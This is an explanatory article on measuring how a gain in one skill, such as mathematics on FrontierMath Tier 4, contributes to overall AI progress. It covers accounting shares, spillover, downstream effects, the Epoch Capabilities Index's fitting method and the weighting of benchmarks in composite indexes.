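# Measuring how much a gain in one skill contributes to overall AI progress

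## What it means for one skill to contribute to overall AI progress

Researchers track AI progress mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most benchmarks test one domain of skill, such as mathematics or software engineering, and models improve faster in some domains than in others. When scores in one domain jump, people want to know how much of overall AI progress the jump accounts for. The answer depends on what goes into the overall figure and on what "accounts for" means, which people rarely specify.

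### The case of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark of several hundred problems, nearly all unpublished, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. Epoch added its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that each writer spent some weeks on research in their own field and then compressed the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. It puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, equivalent to three of the 48 private problems, and 0% for most other leading models. By September 2026 the best score was 97.6%, which OpenAI reported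 for a newer model in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason at length and run code, within a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns its answer. The scoring is mechanical, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

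The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The corrected version of June 2026 repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped seven, leaving 43. If none of those 19 faulty problems could be scored as correct, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the old set. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on that set, a record at the time (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). On the same assumption, that was already about three-fifths of the available points, so part of the later rise came from fixing the test. Epoch had also raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching the limit (changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). The improvement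 is real and very large, but the rise of "92 percentage points" does not measure it cleanly because the test conditions also changed.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. That access does not seem to have given its earlier models an advantage on those problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems open to OpenAI and 10 of the 20 that Epoch held back. This is reassuring about the earlier records, but it is not direct evidence about Astra.

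Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain private, so even a far better mathematician could solve only one more. The frontier, which is the best result that any model released up to a given date has achieved, therefore has almost no room to rise on this test. Many other benchmarks are also saturated. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, examined 54 benchmarks and found 13 on which the best models exceed 90%. They also rejected about a third of their hardest candidate tasks as broken, which suggests that the errors in FrontierMath were not unusual.

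AI can saturate a test of research-level mathematics without having mastered mathematical research. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AIs on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AIs had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four AIs solved none, although Astra scored 97.6% on another hard mathematics test. A percentage score depends as much on the difficulty chosen for the test as on the model.

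### Three things "contribute" can mean

One way to estimate how much the rise on Tier 4 contributed to AI progress is to look at an aggregate index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on Tier 4 and from 72.7% to 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, an aggregate index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, it rose from 60.9 to 61.2. Someone who looked only at the index would conclude that Astra was barely better than Sol.

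Yet on a later version of the same index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, twenty times the earlier gap, although neither model had changed. According to the changelog for version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the company had dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had saturated it. It had also added harder tasks and given more weight to tests that developers cannot see.

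The makers' choices also affect the *accounting share*, which is the part of a rise in an aggregate index that comes arithmetically from one domain. If the index is a weighted average, this share is the domain's gain multiplied by its weight, divided by the rise in the whole index. If the index doesn't include mathematics, the share for mathematics is zero, however much the models improve at it.

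Someone who asks how much mathematics contributed may instead mean *spillover*: improvement in one domain caused by training or progress in another. Better mathematical reasoning might, for instance, make a model a better programmer. We can't tell from a table of scores whether it did. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, rose from 37.3% to 57.9%, but OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and any of these could have raised both the mathematics and coding scores. Correlations across many models have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on their 54 benchmarks and found that a single shared factor explained most of the variation in scores, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Spillover would produce that pattern, but so would developers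 improving every kind of training at the same time. To tell these explanations apart, we need to compare models that differ only in the training under study.

A gain in one domain can also make a *downstream contribution*, which is its effect on an outcome outside the tests, such as the speed of AI research or the output of an economy. For mathematics, the nearest outcome is mathematical research itself, where there is some evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives a broader indicator. In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) acknowledged the use of AI. In August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Astra came out only in September, so earlier models must have produced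 that rise. An acknowledgement also shows only that an author used AI and chose to disclose it, not that the work went faster. None of this evidence shows whether better mathematics speeds up research in other fields, such as chemistry or AI.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the three can differ. Suppose an index takes the plain average of four domains. A laboratory releases a new model after adding a large set of mathematics problems and a smaller set of coding tasks to its training, along with some general improvements. It then trains the new model twice more, once without the added mathematics and once without the added coding tasks, which would be very expensive in practice. The laboratory also counts how many AI experiments its staff finish each month with the help of each model.

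| | Old model | New model | New model, no added maths | New model, no added coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Software | 50 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Science | 50 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Office work | 40 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Index (average) | 40 | 52 | 41.75 | 51.25 |
| Experiments per month | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The index rises by 12 points. Mathematics gains 40 points and has a weight of one quarter, so it adds 10 of the 12 points, an accounting share of 83%. Software adds 1 point, or about 8%.

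The spillover from mathematics is much smaller. Without the added mathematics training, the software score falls from 54 to 53, and the science and office work scores stay the same. The mathematics training therefore caused one of the eight points that the three other domains gained in total.

The ranking reverses for the laboratory's own research. The staff finish 11 experiments a month with or without the model's added mathematics, so its downstream contribution to their work is zero. Without the added coding tasks, which account for only 8% of the index's rise, they would finish 10, so coding accounts for the entire increase. The result might well have been the opposite if the outcome had been theorems proved in university mathematics departments, so a downstream contribution means little unless the outcome is specified.

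### Why mathematics and software come up so often

Mathematics and software are unusual in that a computer can check whether the work is right. Epoch gives this as one reason for testing AI on mathematics; another is that the hardest problems reach the edge of human knowledge. In software, an evaluator can run a program against a set of tests. Judging a legal brief or a lesson plan takes a qualified person, which costs money, and qualified people may disagree.

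The same convenience makes these domains easy to train on. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more probable. Developers can repeat this over huge numbers of problems without anyone reading the attempts. They rarely publish how they divide training among domains, so the belief that mathematics and code receive the most rests largely on this practical advantage. AI laboratories also have a commercial reason to train on software, since they sell coding tools and employ many programmers who use them.

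This kind of training lies behind reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. Scores collected by Epoch AI allow a rough comparison between o1 and the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. The score rose from 0% to 9% on the FrontierMath problems of that time and from 23% to 62% on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, but fell from 40% to 37% on a test of visual physics. The gains extended beyond checkable subjects, as the score on SimpleBench, which tests common sense, also rose from 18% to 40%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether that gain was spillover or came from some other difference between the two models.

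Progress can vary widely even within one domain. In software engineering, Shi and colleagues found that models have nearly saturated competitive coding problems and are improving fast at fixing faults in existing projects, but still struggle to make software run faster. Percentages on such different tests are hard to combine, which is part of the appeal of another measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The unit is easy to understand and has no ceiling at 100%, but the result still depends on which tasks the evaluators pick, and a horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other kinds of work.

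If the domains that are easiest to score are also the easiest to train on, an index built from whatever benchmarks exist will probably be weighted towards the skills that improve fastest. This is a reason not to take any overall figure at face value.

### Who needs the answer, and how to get one

Forecasters extend past trends into the future, but a trend driven mostly by gains in mathematics is a poor guide to office work unless those gains carry over to it. Laboratories that want to know whether progress has sped up must distinguish a general acceleration from rapid gains in one or two well-trained domains. They also need to know whether better coding is speeding up their own research, since that could lead to further progress. Governments have to prepare for effects on jobs, science and security, and the overall figure hardly matters for some of these. OpenAI, for example, judged that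 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules, a judgement that doesn't depend on the model's average score.

Measuring a skill's contribution first requires a common scale, because a rise from 83.0% to 97.6% on one test can't be compared directly with a rise from 72.7% to 74.1% on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one attempt at such a scale. Researchers must then choose how much each skill should count before they can divide a rise in the index among skills or compare how fast different fields are moving. Measuring spillover requires experiments that change the training in one domain and track the effects in others. Measuring the effect on AI research requires evidence from people at work, since no benchmark score contains it. The results can then be checked against what experts believe about the pace of progress and against evidence on whether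 technical workers who feel faster with AI really are.

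## Putting results from different tests on one scale

Percentages from different tests don't share a unit, so averaging them can give absurd results. The scores Epoch AI published with the first edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2025 cover three mathematics tests of very different difficulty. GSM8K consists of school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong secondary-school students, and the third test is the first three levels of FrontierMath.

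| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | no score |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no score | 7% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | September 2024 | 91% | no score | no score |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | August 2025 | no score | 91% | 27% |

If we averaged whatever scores each model has, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from Alibaba, would get 91% and GPT-5 would get 59%, because the Qwen model has a score only on the easiest test.

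No single test can track progress over a long period. GSM8K was nearly saturated by March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 92%, so later models could gain at most eight percentage points. FrontierMath is too hard to distinguish between older models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 is far more capable. No model in Epoch's published table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath.

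### Averaging scores with stated weights

The simplest remedy is to run every model on the same tests and average the results with weights that the makers announce. Artificial Analysis does this for its Intelligence Index, which has the form

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where each s is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 100, and each w is the weight of that test. The weights add up to 1. Version 5.0.1, which was current in November 2026, has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category carries a quarter of the weight. Within coding, for example, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%.

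Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. The four scores average 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0.

Some results don't come as percentages. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects that run over several simulated weeks, Artificial Analysis gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, based largely on comparisons between pairs of models. To include the rating in the average, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A model rated 1,000 gets 25%, and another 100 rating points would add 5 percentage points. The test has a weight of 15%, so this improvement would raise the index by 0.75 points. If the company divided by 1,000, the same improvement would raise the index by twice as much.

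Anyone can audit a stated average by tracing a rise in the index to the tests that produced it. But the average needs a full set of results for every model, and when models saturate a test, the makers have to replace it, so totals from before and after the change can't be compared directly. On 2 November 2026, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that have a page on the company's site. The index is therefore better for comparing current models than for tracking progress over several years.

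### Inferring ability from the pattern of scores

The ECI doesn't need a full set of results. Epoch gives each model one latent ability, which researchers can't observe directly but can infer from the model's pattern of scores. The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

The table above shows how this can work with missing scores. GPT-4 did very well on GSM8K and very badly on OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME must be much harder. GPT-5 did very well on OTIS Mock AIME and poorly on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder still. These overlaps connect GSM8K to FrontierMath even though no model took both, and the other benchmarks in the index add many more links. The first edition put Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 119.8 and GPT-5, at the setting shown in the table, at 149.6, a far more sensible ranking than the average gave.

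The core of the method is one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α describes how quickly benchmark scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

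For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, the equation gives these scores:

| Capability (C) | α(C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −1 | 27% |
| 150 | 0 | 50% |
| 160 | 1 | 73% |
| 180 | 3 | 95% |
| 190 | 4 | 98% |

Ten points of capability add 23 percentage points between 140 and 150, but only about 3 between 180 and 190.

We can also turn the equation around to find the capability that a given score implies:

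C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose the benchmark in the example has 41 problems, the number in the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4. Going from 20 to 21 correct answers raises the model's implied capability by about 1 point, but going from 39 to 40 raises it by about 7, so a single lucky answer near the top can change the estimate a lot.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability more sharply, but models saturate it sooner.

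### Estimating all the values at once

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so researchers have to estimate them together from the scores. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would share enough benchmarks to link the tests.

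The researchers started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusted all the values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. This usually takes a few seconds. The method doesn't use release dates or the computing power used in training, so the researchers didn't assume the rise in capability they found over time.

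The scores alone don't determine the values. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, each difference C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The predictions also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Researchers must therefore fix two values by convention, much as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

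On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On Epoch's public index (ECI), these two models are set to 130 and 150, so one unit in the paper corresponds to about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 in the paper would therefore convert to an ECI of about 125.0, compared with 125.7 in the first edition of the index.

### How well the scale fits

Ho and colleagues checked the fit by comparing the scores their equation predicts with the actual scores. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. So one number per model summarises the scores fairly well. This is weaker evidence that the equation would predict new scores, because the researchers fitted it to these same results.

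A comparison with time horizons is more independent. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models for which METR, a research organisation, had published a horizon. On the remaining models, the line had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

This is encouraging, but newer models do better on almost everything, so any two reasonable measures of AI capability would probably correlate over the period. Repeating the check on the current index would also no longer be an independent test, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index's data.

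The estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When a test is new and hard, most models score close to zero, on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where very different difficulties predict almost the same score. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests. This matters for mathematics because FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of these tests.

### The index in 2026

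The first edition of the ECI covered 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* still gave a count of 41 benchmarks in June 2026, but by September Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reported 59, with published values for 264 models. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because too few scores exist for them.

Epoch adjusts many of the scores before it fits the index. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing yields 25%, so Epoch counts 25% as 0% and 62.5% as 50%. If a test has a known error rate, Epoch scales the scores up so that a perfect model could reach 100%. It puts the error rate of the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a score of 30% counts as 50%. When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch keeps the best score on each benchmark.

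In November 2026, Epoch also changed how it estimates the values. *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. The earlier method looked for the single set of values that best fits the scores, and the first edition got its margins of error by repeating that search on random resamples of the data. A Bayesian fit instead calculates how probable each possible set of values is, given the scores. For each model, Epoch now reports the average of these possible values and a range that contains the true value with 90% probability, if the method's assumptions hold. To compare two models, one can count how often each has the higher value across the sets of values that the fit produces.

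Epoch AI still uses the same core equation, but it now also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. At an expected score of 95%, the assumed spread is a little under half of the spread at 50%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the fit. A model with only very high or very low scores would be hard to place.

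### What an index point means

One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The equation defines a point more exactly through a model's odds on a benchmark, which are its expected score divided by its expected share of failures. A gain of ΔC points multiplies these odds by e^(αΔC). In the worked example, ten points multiply the odds by about 2.7, whether the model starts at 140 or at 180. In this sense all steps on the scale are equal, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a jump from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

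However, the steps are equal only because of the curve that the researchers chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI capability, which has no natural unit, with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. We could stretch the upper part of the ECI scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and get the same predicted scores. Benchmark scores therefore can't show whether two ten-point gains are really the same size, and a trend that looks straight on one version of the scale would curve on another.

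When Epoch launched the index, it reported that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, a more concrete measure. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted implies about 4.5 points per doubling. Both figures describe models released up to 2025, and the relationship may not hold for later ones.

Ratios of ECI values aren't meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable. Small differences don't mean much either. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4, and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with an interval from 158.9 to 164.7. The two anchor models have no interval, because Epoch fixes their values and measures every other model relative to them.

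A model's value can also change from one edition to the next:

| Model | First edition (2025) | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | 141.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 |

The models had not changed, but Epoch estimates all the values together, so scores from new models and benchmarks can shift the values of old ones. Part of the increase probably comes from the rule of keeping the best score across settings, since the first edition listed many settings separately. The table shows each model's highest value in that edition. Comparing Kimi K2's value from the newer edition with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from the older one would put Kimi K2 ahead, 140.6 to 139.2, although it trails in both editions.

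### Why the index assumes a single ability

The equation has only one capability value per model, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at coding and poor at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and used a single value mainly for simplicity. Researchers had hardly tested ways of combining so many different benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues wanted to know whether the simplest version would be informative before anyone built a more complicated one. They think it was, because the resulting rankings agree with experts' impressions and the capability values predict most benchmark scores well. There are exceptions, though, such as Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

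The assumption is a problem for anyone who wants to know how much one skill contributes. Suppose a new model improves only at mathematics. Its higher mathematics scores raise its estimated capability, which also raises its predicted scores in software and every other domain. Its actual scores in those domains haven't changed, so they fall short of the predictions and pull the estimate back down. The published value falls between what the mathematics scores and the other scores would each imply. Its exact position depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch has included and how much information each one gives about a model at that level.

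## Choosing how much each skill counts

Suppose a new model scores ten percentage points higher than its predecessor on both coding tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the same on every other test. The improvement adds 2.5 points to its score on that index, 1.5 points on the company's Engineering Index, and nothing on its Legal Index. The gains differ only because the indexes give the coding tests different weights, and the right weights depend on what the index is for.

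Makers of an index can weight every test equally, weight every domain equally, base the weights on the work people do, or estimate them with a statistical fit.

### Equal weights

Giving every test the same weight still involves a judgement about whether mathematics matters more than law, because a subject with more tests counts for more. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and at least eight of them are mathematics tests, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. A plain average would give mathematics about 14% of the weight. Adding another mathematics test would increase that share, even if the test measured nothing new. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, warns against such double counting. The problem is worse for AI because mathematics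 and code tests are cheap to score, so there are many of them.

Weighting domains equally removes this bias. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Its score gives a 10% weight to each of ten broad abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. The ten include mathematics, visual processing and speed, but not programming. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Mathematics rose from 4 points to the maximum of 10, so it supplied 6 of the 30 points gained.

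Because GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, later gains on research-level problems can't raise this score. That is reasonable for a measure of how close AI is to an educated adult, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of how far AI has advanced. The score also depends on how the researchers divide the domains. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing long-term memories and retrieving them as two abilities. If they had merged the two, each of the nine remaining abilities would have counted for 11% of the score.

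Artificial Analysis also gives its four categories equal weight now, but it hasn't always done so. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, coding counted for 25% of the Intelligence Index in January 2026, 24% from June, 20% in September, and 25% again since October. The same improvement in coding therefore added a quarter more to the index in October than in September. The October version also moved GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, from the general category to knowledge work.

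### Weights from the work people do

An index meant to show how useful AI is at work can take its weights from descriptions of jobs. Artificial Analysis does this for six fields, using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. For its engineering index, the company lists common engineering tasks, chooses benchmarks that resemble them, and sets each capability's weight by how often the tasks call for it. Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index* gives these weights:

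| Capability | Weight | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering knowledge | 30% | Science, engineering and mathematics questions from AA-Omniscience |
| Science | 20% | CritPt (physics problems) and Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Reasoning | 20% | HLE-Diamond |
| Coding | 15% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0 |
| Knowledge work | 15% | AA-Briefcase |

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, and HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Mathematics is not listed separately, although engineers use it constantly. It counts through the factual questions and the tests of physics and reasoning.

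The weights in the other fields are quite different, as Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets out:

| Index | Knowledge of the field | AA-Briefcase | HLE-Diamond | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 30% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Finance and accounting | 25% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Legal | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
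| Economics | 30% | 30% | 25% | 0% |

Coding has a weight in only one of the six indexes. A forecaster should therefore expect to learn little from them about how better coding models will directly affect law firms, unless better coding also improves performance on the other tests.

These weights have a clearer rationale than equal ones, but they are still approximate. They are based on how often tasks call for a capability, which can differ from how much time it takes or how much it is worth. An engineer may check a safety margin only occasionally, but a mistake could have serious consequences. The tests also represent the work only loosely. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond to represent both interpreting statutes in the Legal Index and sizing calculations in the Engineering Index. A model that improves at only one of these may show little improvement on HLE-Diamond, or may appear to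 have improved at both.

In 2025, OpenAI used economic data differently to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work assignments. Its researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, counting an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks involved no physical labour. This produced 44 occupations, from software developers to concierges.

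GDPval uses wages to choose its occupations, but not to weight them. Its public part has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so a plain average gives concierges the same weight as software developers. Weighting the results by total wages would have made software developers count for much more.

Economic weights suit questions about AI's near-term effect on jobs. They are less suitable for judging long-term effects because they describe the present economy. Few people work as research mathematicians, so weighting skills by wages gives research mathematics a tiny weight, even if an advance there could matter a great deal later. The weights will also become outdated if AI makes some kinds of work very cheap, because people will change what they buy and which tasks they do themselves.

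### Stated and effective weights

A test's stated weight is the one the index's makers announce. Its effective weight is how much the index actually moves when the test's score changes. The two may differ, and one reason is that scores vary more on some tests than on others. For example, an index might give two unrelated tests a stated weight of 50% each, while models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first test and 5 on the second. The first test then accounts for 94% of the variance in the index, so it almost completely determines the ranking.

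Correlations complicate this further, because models that score higher on one test usually score higher on others too. In *Ratings and Rankings*, published in 2013, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli proposed a measure that allows for both effects, Pearson's correlation ratio:

importance of component x = Var(E[index | x]) / Var(index)

To calculate this measure for an AI index, we would group models with similar scores on test x, average the index within each group, and see how much of the index's total variation those averages account for. Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six existing indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. A component's stated weight often differed greatly from its measured importance. In many cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of weights would have given the components the importance that the indicator's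 makers intended.

This measure shows which tests track the ranking, but not what would happen if a model improved at only one of them. A mathematics test outside the index has a stated weight of zero but could still have a high correlation ratio, because better models are usually better at mathematics too. To find out how much a gain in one skill moves the index, we have to change that skill's score and hold the others fixed. The effect is the stated weight in a weighted average, but we have to derive it for a fitted index such as the ECI.

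### How a fitted index weights its tests

Epoch AI says the ECI gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. Epoch doesn't publish a list of weights, because a benchmark's weight changes with the model being measured. How much extra weight a benchmark gets follows from the least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used for the original version of the index.

A model's ability C is the value that minimises Σ(y − p)², where y is its actual score on a test, p is its predicted score, and the sum runs over all the tests the model took. Let g be the amount by which a predicted score rises for each unit of ability. For the ECI's S-shaped curve, this is

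g = αp(1 − p)

where α is the test's slope. At the best fit, the prediction errors balance:

Σ g(y − p) = 0

Now let the model's score on test b rise by a small amount, dy. This adds g_b·dy to the left-hand side. To restore the balance, ability has to rise by some amount dC. Every predicted score then rises by g·dC, which takes Σg²·dC away again. Setting the two equal gives

dC = g_b·dy / Σg²

Take a model with one score in mathematics and one in coding, both on tests with a slope of 1:

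| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Score (p) | 50% | 90% |
| g = p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Rise in ability from 5 more percentage points | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The sum of the squares is 0.25² + 0.09² = 0.0706. Five extra points in mathematics therefore raise ability by 0.25 × 0.05 / 0.0706, or about 0.18, while the same gain in coding raises it by about 0.06. The mathematics score has almost three times the influence of the coding score, although nobody chose to favour mathematics.

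Going from 90% to 95% is harder than going from 50% to 55%, so it also helps to compare equal improvements in underlying ability. If the model's mathematical ability rises by one unit, its mathematics score rises by g and its overall ability rises by g²/Σg². These shares add up to one, and in the example they are 89% for mathematics and 11% for coding, an even more uneven split.

This derivation is approximate because it treats the difficulties and slopes as fixed, ignores the penalty on large values (regularisation), and assumes that the predicted scores match the actual ones. The general index that Epoch AI now publishes comes from a Bayesian fit, which assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. If their spread is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the usual formula for right-or-wrong answers, and the errors are weighted accordingly, five extra points would raise ability by about 0.15 in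 either domain. Scores near the top respond less to ability but are also less noisy, and in this example the two effects cancel. For equal improvements in underlying ability, mathematics would still have about 74% of the weight.

In both versions, a test counts most for models that get about half of it right. How much it counts can change quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the factor p(1 − p) was about 0.06 for o4-mini, which scored 6.3%, 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.0%, and only 0.02 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, which uses the ECI's curve as a toy model, notes that questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive to a narrow range of ability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broader range, but with fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

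A skill's weight also depends on how many tests measure it. If a model scores 50% on each of five tests with the same slope, four in mathematics and one in coding, mathematics gets 80% of the weight. Data-driven weights therefore don't solve the double-counting problem. Epoch avoids one case of it by using only the newer score when a model has taken both versions of a FrontierMath test.

Weights inferred from data have an advantage for predicting how a model will do on tests it hasn't taken, because the scores that are most informative about shared ability count most. But these weights don't measure importance to society, and Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Fitting several abilities for each model, as *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does, would describe specialised models better, but someone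 would still have to weight the abilities to get one overall number. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions another planned solution, letting users choose their own subset of benchmarks and see how the results change.

### When the basket changes

Statisticians who measure inflation have to decide which basket of goods to price. A Laspeyres index compares prices in two years using the basket that people bought in the earlier year. A Paasche index uses the later year's basket. For an AI index, test scores take the place of prices, and weights take the place of quantities:

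gain on the old basket = Σ old weight × (new model's score − old model's score)

gain on the new basket = Σ new weight × (new model's score − old model's score)

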